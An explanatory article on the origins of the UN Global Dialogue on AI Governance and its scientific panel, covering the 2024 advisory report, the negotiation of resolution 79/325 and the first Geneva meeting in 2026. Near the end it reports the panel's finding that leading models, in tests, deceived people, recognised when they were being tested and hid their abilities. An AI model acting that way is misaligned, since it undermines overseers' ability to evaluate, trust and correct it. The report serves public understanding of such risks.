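# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: Origins and Early Assessments

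## How the United Nations came to promise a forum on AI, 2023 to 2024

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations forum on how to govern artificial intelligence. All 193 UN member states may attend, and companies, researchers, engineers and civil society groups also take part. The UN General Assembly created the forum in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who present a yearly report on AI at the Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the forum's official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

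The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules. It produces a summary by the meeting's chairs and some material for other UN processes, as Global Partners Digital explains in *UN AI Governance*. Diplomats call such a forum "multistakeholder", meaning that it is open to companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society as well as governments. The term refers only to who may attend, not to who may speak or for how long, and governments still make the formal decisions at the UN.

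### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any subject and make recommendations on it. Its resolutions addressed to governments are only recommendations, and only the Security Council can pass binding ones. The Institute of International Law (1987), an association of jurists, read the Charter the same way, but added that the Assembly's recommendations can help international law develop. The Assembly has more power over the UN itself. It approves the budget and can set up new bodies, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. So the Assembly could create a forum and a scientific panel on AI, but it could not make governments act on their conclusions.

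Nobody has to obey a resolution, so it matters a good deal how many governments support it. This is the main reason the Assembly prefers to adopt texts by consensus, which it does about 80 per cent of the time, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Consensus here means only that no member state asks for a vote, so one government can prevent it even if the other 192 agree on the text. A government that dislikes a text can also let it pass and then explain its reservations. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each delegation voted, including any that stood alone.

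The preference for consensus gives every delegation something close to a veto, and many use it to extract concessions. But the United Nations' *Action Phase*, another part of the same guide, explains that a government that holds out too long may provoke the majority into calling a vote. The government will then lose the vote and perhaps also the concessions it had already won.

### The countries with no seat

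In 2023 some governments were already discussing AI in several places outside the UN, but most of the world's governments had no part in these discussions. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had issued a ministers' statement. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had published AI principles in 2019. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024.

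The best-known measure of the gap comes from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, as the United Nations page on the body records. In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which member states had endorsed each. The seven were:

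- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) summit declarations

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. In Eastern Europe, one of 23 countries had joined none, and all 29 in the group of Western European and other states had joined at least one.

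The figure of seven is not very informative, because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement and the seven countries are the G7's members. No other country could have been party to every initiative. The figure of 118 is a better measure, but it also depends on what is counted. The Advisory Body left out regional arrangements, and it did not count a country as involved just because the European Union or the African Union was. It also left out the UN's own instruments, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Some of the 118 countries had a real stake in the technology. A draft slide deck from the Advisory Body, on the website of the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, lists nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

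The Advisory Body drew two arguments from the count. The first was that fairness requires giving people affected by a technology a say in its rules. The second was that rules covering only part of the world would be less effective, because they invite a race to the bottom elsewhere and because the effects of an AI accident may cross several borders before anyone responds. I find no reason in the report to doubt the first argument. The second faces a difficulty that the Advisory Body itself named, which is that a few companies in a few countries develop most of the technology. A forum of 193 states would give a voice to many governments that have little control over that technology.

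### From functions to institutions

The Advisory Body's interim report of 21 December 2023 listed seven functions that somebody would have to carry out but left open what kind of institution the world needed. The United Nations' press release for the launch, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), gives as examples scanning the horizon for risks and supporting international collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent. The report also contained five guiding principles, which Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* found too general to be useful in practice without more detail.

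Consultations with more than 2,000 people followed. The final report, published on 19 September 2024, proposed seven institutions to carry out the functions. Two of these proposals led directly to the Panel and the Dialogue.

The scientific panel was to consist of independent experts from many disciplines. They would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. They would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when a new risk appeared. The Advisory Body modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments inform the yearly UN climate conferences.

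The policy dialogue was to meet twice a year on the margins of existing UN meetings, with one meeting leaning towards opportunities and the other towards risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. The Advisory Body gave the dialogue four tasks:

- to share good practice in AI governance
- to promote common understandings on how developers and users should put governance measures into effect, so that different countries' rules can work together
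- to let governments share, voluntarily, significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their capacity to respond
- to discuss the scientific panel's reports

The other five proposals were an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for the governance of training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the others. The fund and the network were for countries that lacked computing power, data and trained people. Through them, the Advisory Body aimed only to put "a floor under the AI divide", and it said it was unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest struggle to acquire.

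### The agency that the Advisory Body did not recommend

The Advisory Body's terms of reference had asked it to consider a new international agency for AI, but it decided against recommending one for the time being. Its stated reasons were largely practical. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Advisory Body's members also wanted proposals the UN could carry out within about a year.

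The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such a body, rests on a bargain in which countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against further weapons. That bargain concerns specific materials, largely under the control of states, and weapons that are costly to build and hard to hide. The Advisory Body argued that AI has none of these features. The agencies for civil aviation and shipping were also imperfect models, because they deal with technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones.

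The Advisory Body accepted that these arguments against copying an existing agency don't show that AI needs no agency at all. It named developments that could justify a stronger institution, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. It also recognized that if governments waited for such signs, any response might come too late, so it proposed keeping watch in the meantime. The scientific panel could commission research on the question. Besides hosting discussion, the policy dialogue could help provide early warning by becoming the place where governments tell each other about incidents, much as they do through the IAEA on nuclear safety.

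### Two resolutions, two agendas

While the Advisory Body was still working, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China. Both passed by consensus and concern only civilian uses.

The UN General Assembly adopted the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), as resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Member states encouraged one another to test systems for risks before deployment, to let users and outsiders report faults and misuse, and to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. They also called on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution allows for each country's own regulatory approach and calls for safeguards to be "internationally interoperable", that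 is, able to work together across borders. Member states recognised a need for continued discussion of AI governance but did not set up a forum for it.

China's text, resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the infrastructure, skills and technology to develop and use AI. In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), governments said that all states should enjoy equal opportunities in AI, encouraged richer ones to share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". That last phrase may have been aimed at American policy. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to attack a proposed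 American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, and said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

The two texts overlap, and Fu called them complementary. China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one. Both contain the same resolve to bridge the AI divides between and within countries, and the American text has a long passage on help for developing countries.

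They differ more on the UN's role. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution supports only a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a much older and less contentious idea. Any forum the Assembly later created would therefore start with two agendas, one about safeguards that national systems could share and one about access to the technology, and no agreement on how much authority the UN should have over either.

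### The promise in the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly promised the forum on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York. The promise was part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the Assembly adopted as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future.

The Compact's adoption was in doubt until the end. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2024) reports that more than ten states had objected to drafts under the "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. At the summit, Russia and five other sponsors proposed amending the Pact to state that the UN must not intervene in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions,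 including China's. Nobody then asked for a vote on the Pact, so it passed by consensus with the Compact attached. China's foreign ministry welcomed the result and described the UN as the main channel for digital governance.

IISD (2025), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, points out that the Advisory Body had recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue before they entered the Compact. But the Advisory Body published its final report only three days before the summit, when the Compact had already been through several drafts. The ideas probably reached the negotiators earlier, through briefings the Advisory Body held for governments during the year.

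Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reproduces the promise from paragraph 56 of the Compact. Governments committed to establishing, within the UN, a multidisciplinary scientific panel with "balanced geographic representation" to promote understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". They also committed to initiating a Global Dialogue on AI Governance "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", to be held "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings".

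Those two clauses omit much of the Advisory Body's design, including twice-yearly meetings of the Dialogue, a role for it in sharing incidents, and a link to the Panel's reports. They also leave open how often the Dialogue will meet, who will chair it, what a meeting should produce, how many experts will sit on the Panel, and who will choose them. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators to lead governments in negotiating these terms, and it took until August 2025 to reach a text that the Assembly would adopt.

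## The negotiation of the mandate, January to August 2025

The two co-facilitators, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, received their task in November 2024, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Talks began on 17 January 2025. The text went through an elements paper, a first ("zero") draft and five revisions (rev1 to rev5) before the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/325 on 26 August.

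Governments negotiated the mandate almost entirely in closed meetings. The UN's timetable, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists twelve sessions for member states and two for everybody else, on 18 February and 2 April. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that those two lasted a couple of hours each. Because the other meetings were closed, there is little direct evidence of what individual governments asked for. Most of the evidence has to come from comparing the drafts and from what delegations told the Assembly on the day of adoption.

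### What the Dialogue should lead to

From rev1 onwards, every published draft had a different answer to the question of what governments should produce once they had finished talking.

| Text | Date (2025) | What the Dialogue should lead to | Who would lead the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | "Non-binding outputs" | Not specified |
| Zero draft | 19 March | A summary of each meeting | Co-Chairs of the Dialogue |
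| Rev1 | 15 May | A declaration adopted by the Assembly, prepared before each New York meeting | Co-Chairs of the Dialogue |
| Rev2 | 4 June | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact | Not specified |
| Rev3 | 24 June | An Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review | Two new co-facilitators |
| Rev4 | 17 July | A negotiated declaration, as an input to the review | Co-facilitators of the review |
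| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August | Consultations "to agree on common understandings", as an input to the review | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |

The early papers asked for very little. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) mentioned only non-binding outputs and suggestions to the Panel about what to study. Under the zero draft, two Co-Chairs would summarise each meeting, as CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports. (CADE is a civil society project on digital policy that followed the drafts.)

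Rev1 went much further. The Co-Chairs would consult on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt before each Dialogue in New York, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Meetings were to alternate between New York and Geneva, so governments would have negotiated a new text on AI every second year. The declarations would not have been binding, but each could have built on the one before.

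The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", as it told the Assembly at adoption (Group of 77, 2025). Iran said the bloc had asked in a letter for a negotiated outcome every two years. Such an outcome would appeal to countries with no large AI company because they have little influence over the technology but have the same vote as the United States in a UN negotiation.

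Rev2, the second revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dropped both the two-year cycle and the separate document. It instead gave AI governance "a substantive chapter" in the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly will hold at its 82nd session, opening in September 2027. The chapter would take the first two Dialogues into account, but it would be one part of a much wider review of digital policy.

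Rev3, the United Nations text of 24 June, made the clause stronger again. It asked the Assembly's President to appoint two co-facilitators to consult governments on a separate resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly was to adopt before the review. There would be one text rather than a series, but it would have the standing of an Assembly resolution. This proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

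Rev4, the United Nations text of 17 July, removed that standing. It still called for "intergovernmental negotiations", but these would lead to a declaration that the draft did not require the Assembly to adopt. Companies and civil society groups could also endorse the declaration.

The last change removed the document altogether. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. They must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, who no longer have a document to endorse. "Consultations" is a looser word than "negotiations", but governments are still supposed to agree on something. The resolution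 does not specify what form the agreement should take or what happens if they fail to reach one.

The known opponents of a negotiated outcome had different reasons. Seven organisations and three individuals argued in a joint letter on 4 April that governments should not use the Dialogue to regulate AI through negotiated texts, because this would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN (ARTICLE 19, *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation*, 2025). They wanted a place where people affected by AI could talk directly to its developers. When the mandate was adopted, the United States objected to any search for agreed positions, as part of its broader rejection of global AI governance.

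### The silence procedure and the fifth revision

The co-facilitators had hoped to finish in June. In a letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they would put the text under the silence procedure soon after a meeting on 11 June. But on 17 June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support rev2. The co-facilitators produced rev3 instead.

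On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández circulated rev4, which they called the final draft, and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day, New York time, to object.

A fifth revision, in a file dated 1 August, replaced rev4 and accompanied the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) later that month. Presumably at least one government had objected to rev4, since the co-facilitators would have had no reason to reopen a text that had passed. The UN's published papers on the talks do not show who objected or to what, and the timetable on its website stops at rev4.

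Only two paragraphs differ in substance between rev4 and the adopted text, which gives some idea of what was in dispute. The adopted text drops the declaration from paragraph 8 and changes paragraph 3, on choosing the Panel. Rev3 had instructed the Secretary-General to give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments and to "other nominations", and had allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. Rev4 removed the instruction and replaced the nationality limit with a limit of two members from the same affiliation, such as a company or university. The adopted text includes both limits and restores the instruction only for candidates nominated by governments.

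The change to paragraph 8 suited governments that wanted no negotiated outcome, and the change to paragraph 3 suited those that wanted a larger role in nominations, one of the demands of the Group of 77 and China. This looks like a trade, although two unrelated objections would have produced the same changes. The American statement at adoption suggests that the United States sought the first change, but does not prove it.

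The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft on 18 August, according to the UN General Assembly record. This is common for texts negotiated by co-facilitators. Some commentators wrongly call the resolution American-sponsored, perhaps confusing it with the American-led resolution of March 2024.

### Who would choose and oversee the Panel

The zero draft divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers, an equal number from each regional group. The signatories of the April letter feared that governments could use the advisers to neutralise the experts' findings.

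Rev1 merged the committees into one Panel of 40 and had an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 choose its members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of that committee, and a new body, the Plenary on AI, would elect the other half from candidates put forward by governments. The Plenary would be a subsidiary of the General Assembly and meet twice a year. It would also discuss the Panel's work, give the Panel input, and decide when and where the next Dialogue took place.

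Rev2 dropped both bodies. Instead, the Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend 40 names, and the Assembly would appoint them. This method remained in the final text. Rev2 called the 40 names a "closed list", but later drafts left out "closed". The Panel would report once a year to an ordinary meeting of the Assembly instead of to the Plenary, and rev3 raised this to up to twice a year.

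Iran told the Assembly that the Group of 77 and China had wanted a plenary mechanism, and regretted that it was dropped. There is no public record of who opposed it. Opponents may have objected that the Plenary would give governments a permanent channel for influencing a panel that was meant to be independent, or that its meetings would need funding.

### Money, computing power and military AI

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat, drawing on the UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency (the ITU) and UNESCO. From rev2 on, the Secretary-General had to provide support "within existing resources". The resolution therefore gives the two new bodies no budget of their own. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including to travel costs for participants from developing countries, and requires them to be public.

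Just before adoption, a UN official gave the Assembly a partial cost estimate of $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate left out travel, as well as many of the meetings, whose cost the official said the UN could not estimate until it knew their format, place and length. The UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on having enough cash, including from voluntary contributions.

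Developing countries did better on access to technology. Rev2 had listed only "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue. A week after Global Partners Digital reported the refusal by the Group of 77 and China, rev3 expanded this topic to cover access to AI applications and help with high-performance computing and related skills. It also added a seventh topic, on open-source software, open data and open AI models, and a separate paragraph on how UN agencies help countries build capacity. The timing suggests a concession to the bloc. None of these additions commits anyone to provide computers or money, and Iran complained that the final text contained no dedicated fellowships for people from developing countries.

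The exclusion of military AI also became more explicit with each draft. Rev2 only recalled that the Compact concerns the non-military domain. Rev3 stated that the resolution itself did not cover military uses, and rev4 extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia drew attention to this wording at adoption and said that governments were already discussing military AI in other forums, chiefly the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Global Partners Digital worried that the exclusion might extend to many "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, even where they affect human rights.

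### What civil society and industry asked for

The April letter's clearest success was on the venue. The zero draft had set the first Dialogue for New York in September 2025. The signatories called this "deeply concerning", given the political climate and the risks facing civil society from poorer countries, and asked for somewhere safer and more inclusive, such as Geneva. Later drafts moved the first full meeting to Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and left only a launch event in New York in 2025. CADE's reports differ on when the meeting was moved. Its summary of rev1 already puts the first meeting in Geneva in 2026, while CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) says that rev1 still aimed for 2025. The letter may have helped, but a September meeting was also becoming impractical, since governments did not finish the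 mandate until late August.

The signatories also wanted Panel members to go on disclosing their interests after appointment. Rev2 encouraged this and rev3 made it compulsory.

The signatories got much less on human rights. They had asked for human rights law to underlie both bodies and for a defined role for the UN's human rights office. The resolution lists human rights as one of the Dialogue's seven topics, but its paragraphs on the Panel do not mention them. It also does not mention the human rights office or the Internet Governance Forum, the older UN meeting that the signatories wanted the Dialogue to feed into.

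Global Partners Digital, which had signed the letter, called rev2 "a clear regression" in June, objecting to the loss of the appointment committee and to a smaller role for outsiders in the Dialogue. Rev1 had described the thematic discussions as multistakeholder, whereas rev2 applied the word only to the plenary meeting. The final text kept rev2's arrangement on both points. Global Partners Digital had also asked governments to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states. Paragraph 8 partly meets that request, as it provides for contributions from outsiders but leaves the agreement to governments.

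The technology companies' requests came from a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In its comments on the zero draft, CCIA (2025) asked for governments and stakeholders to have an equal opportunity to take part in both bodies, and for industry representatives on the Panel. The resolution gives governments their own high-level segment and sole responsibility for the common understandings. It neither reserves seats on the Panel for industry nor bars company employees from it. CCIA also wanted the new bodies to build on existing work, and the final text is close to this, since the Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. But the resolution omits CCIA's proposal to link the compatibility of national rules to "cross-border access to AI services".

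### The mandate as adopted

Resolution 79/325 creates the Dialogue as a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. The stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides. The discussions are to include seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
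- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability and compatibility of approaches to AI governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The list accommodates the agendas of both 2024 resolutions, the American one on safeguards and the Chinese one on access, without ranking them. The resolution omits one of the Advisory Body's ideas, that governments report AI incidents to each other.

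The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN meeting. Each Dialogue consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics, which gives them considerable influence because two days is a short time for 193 governments to discuss seven topics.

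The Co-Chairs also write the summary. Rev1 would have required them to consult governments and stakeholders on it, but the resolution does not, and governments do not have to approve the text. The Co-Chairs can therefore report disagreements without negotiating every sentence, but no government is committed to anything in the summary.

Under Rev2, the Assembly would have reviewed the Panel and the Dialogue in the high-level review. Under the adopted resolution, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference there, so it could renew, change or end them. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly decides nothing, but it sets no end date for the annual meetings, which suggests that they would continue.

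### The statements at adoption

The UN General Assembly reports that it adopted the resolution without a vote. Nine delegations then spoke. The UN's transcript of the meeting, *General Assembly* (2025), comes from speech recognition software, so its exact wording is not always reliable, but the delegations' positions are clear enough.

Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China. The bloc joined the consensus and called the text balanced, but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, above all help with building capacity. Iran complained that the drafters had largely disregarded the bloc's requests, and insisted that stakeholders should have only a supporting role. China welcomed the resolution and mentioned its own month-old proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

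Speaking for the European Union, Denmark said that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text. The EU's priorities had been the Panel's independence and the multistakeholder character of the Dialogue. Britain regretted that governments could not know the full cost, and stressed that the limit of two Panel members per nationality did not entitle any country to a seat.

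Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future. The United States dissociated itself only from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender, but it also rejected efforts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". It objected to paragraph 8 even in its weakest form, saying that agreeing on common understandings through consultations among governments was unnecessary and inconsistent with keeping the Dialogue "a place for open and frank discussions".

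The UN's press account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, omits all three objections, from Argentina, Iran and the United States, so anyone relying on it would think the consensus was more enthusiastic than it was. Despite its objection, the United States let the AI resolution pass. It did not do so for fear of standing alone, since later in the same meeting it called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions.

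## From the launch to the first meeting in Geneva, September 2025 to July 2026

Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, chaired the launch of the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, during the week of the Assembly's annual debate for heads of government. The meeting was informal and had no decisions to take. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025), Guterres said that the Dialogue would give governments, industry and civil society a space to work out common solutions. Other speakers talked about AI's economic promise, particularly for developing countries, and asked for inclusive rules that could adapt as the technology changed. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which summarises these speeches, does not attribute any of these general points to a particular government.

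The day before the launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Dialogue has no such control, so his statement did not rule out American attendance.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, objecting only to parts of it, but by February 2026 it opposed both of the new bodies. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Panel came before the Assembly on 12 February, the American delegation asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN (2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Argentina, which had dissociated itself from the whole resolution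 in August, neither voted against the list nor abstained. Newsday (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of the Panel had not been transparent. Guterres said the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Those selected included two Americans and two Chinese, the most the resolution allows for any nationality.

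Replying for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay regretted the vote. It said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance and that well-governed AI could improve public services, education and health. This defended the Panel's usefulness but did not address whether the UN had the authority to create it. Baerbock addressed that question in Geneva in July by citing the UN Charter's commitment to international cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. She seems right on the narrow legal point, since the Assembly has wide power to discuss and recommend. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about where the discussions might lead.

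Ukraine abstained for an unrelated reason. It supported the Panel and had joined an EU statement welcoming it, but objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. Its representative alleged that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that these raised a possible conflict of interest. Britain, which voted in favour, asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China asked them to make capacity-building a core issue.

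### Preparing for Geneva

The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, are their countries' ambassadors to the UN in New York. Tammsaar said on the opening day that they had worked on the meeting for 248 days, which means they started at about the beginning of November 2025. They consulted governments and other groups in the first half of 2026. In the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a transcript of a press appearance, Tammsaar said they had received more than 1,500 written submissions. They also set up an online Partnerships Hub, where governments and organisations could list existing projects and look for partners.

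Their main decision was how to fit the resolution's seven topics into two days. The UN's page for the meeting shows how they combined them into four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- AI divides, covering gaps in capacity as well as open-source software, open data and open models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different governance approaches
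- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight

The organisers expected human rights to run through all the discussions, but participants in the consultations asked for a separate theme on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The third theme combined two large subjects in one session of about three hours, and the organisers' questions to both panels were mostly about compatibility.

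According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, one government and one outside organisation would jointly chair each session. The Co-Chairs took applications until 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting. Up to two sessions would run at once, so a one-person delegation could not follow all four.

### The opening and Guterres's four priorities

The meeting opened on 6 July at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. Tammsaar told reporters that it had more than 4,000 participants. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that more than 4,000 people had registered and that more than 170 countries were represented. These figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

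After the opening speeches and the Panel's presentation, government representatives read out statements for the rest of the morning and again on the second afternoon. Each speaker had three minutes, or five if they were a head of state or spoke for a group of countries. The microphone then switched off automatically. The United States and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, were both cut off before they finished. In the plenary for other participants, five people spoke from the floor before a panel discussion began. One of them, Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth organisation, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and counted perhaps 15.

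In his speech, recorded in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Guterres named four priorities. The first was safety. He asked for common baselines for the most capable ("frontier") systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system a child can access, prevent their systems from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human being. The second priority was red lines. He said machines could inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but humans must make those decisions and answer for them.

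Under the third, capacity, he said that more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, and that he would soon send the Assembly recommendations for a global AI fund. Under the fourth, transparency, he asked AI companies to disclose their water use, land use and carbon emissions, and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that the Dialogue concerns only civilian AI.

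The pledge and the environmental initiative depend on companies volunteering, and the fund depends on governments. Baerbock told reporters that the fund would not exist before the Assembly's next session began in September, and she gave no figure for its size.

### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report on the first morning. The members had written it in about six weeks, in seven working groups. The report contains no policy recommendations. Ressa said it covers only what all 40 members could accept, and called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This makes its warnings harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but the report may understate risks on which the members disagreed.

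Bengio said that by some measures AI capabilities had been doubling every few months for several years, with no sign of a slowdown. No known technique can guarantee that an AI system will follow instructions, norms or laws. In tests, leading models had deceived people, recognised that they were being tested and hidden their abilities. Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because they depend largely on what developers choose to reveal. Ressa said that about three months earlier a frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same ability helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

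The Panel found good evidence of benefits from AI tools built for a specific purpose. A program in India had screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It saved people's sight because a health service was already there to treat those who needed it. The Panel also found that AI raises productivity in some well-defined tasks, but that this does not automatically make a whole economy more productive. Some American evidence shows relative employment falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish evidence shows almost no effect so far, and the Panel did not predict mass unemployment.

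The working group on information and democracy reported that people found false claims written by AI as persuasive as true ones, and that small models could be tuned to persuade as well as large ones. It added that the studies measured only short-term effects, in a few countries and languages. Another group found that AI serves only a handful of the world's 7,000 or so languages well. Ressa gave the example of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

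Bilge Demirköz, a member of the Panel, said that the Panel had documented 40 governance models and sets of ethical guidelines. Few had been tested to see whether they worked, and the companies developing the systems had usually run those tests themselves. Song Haitao, presenting the working group on governance, said that a few economies controlled most AI infrastructure and that most countries had no part in setting standards. He also credited China with empowering developing countries through its cooperation with the UN, which was odd in a presentation by a panel that answers to no government.

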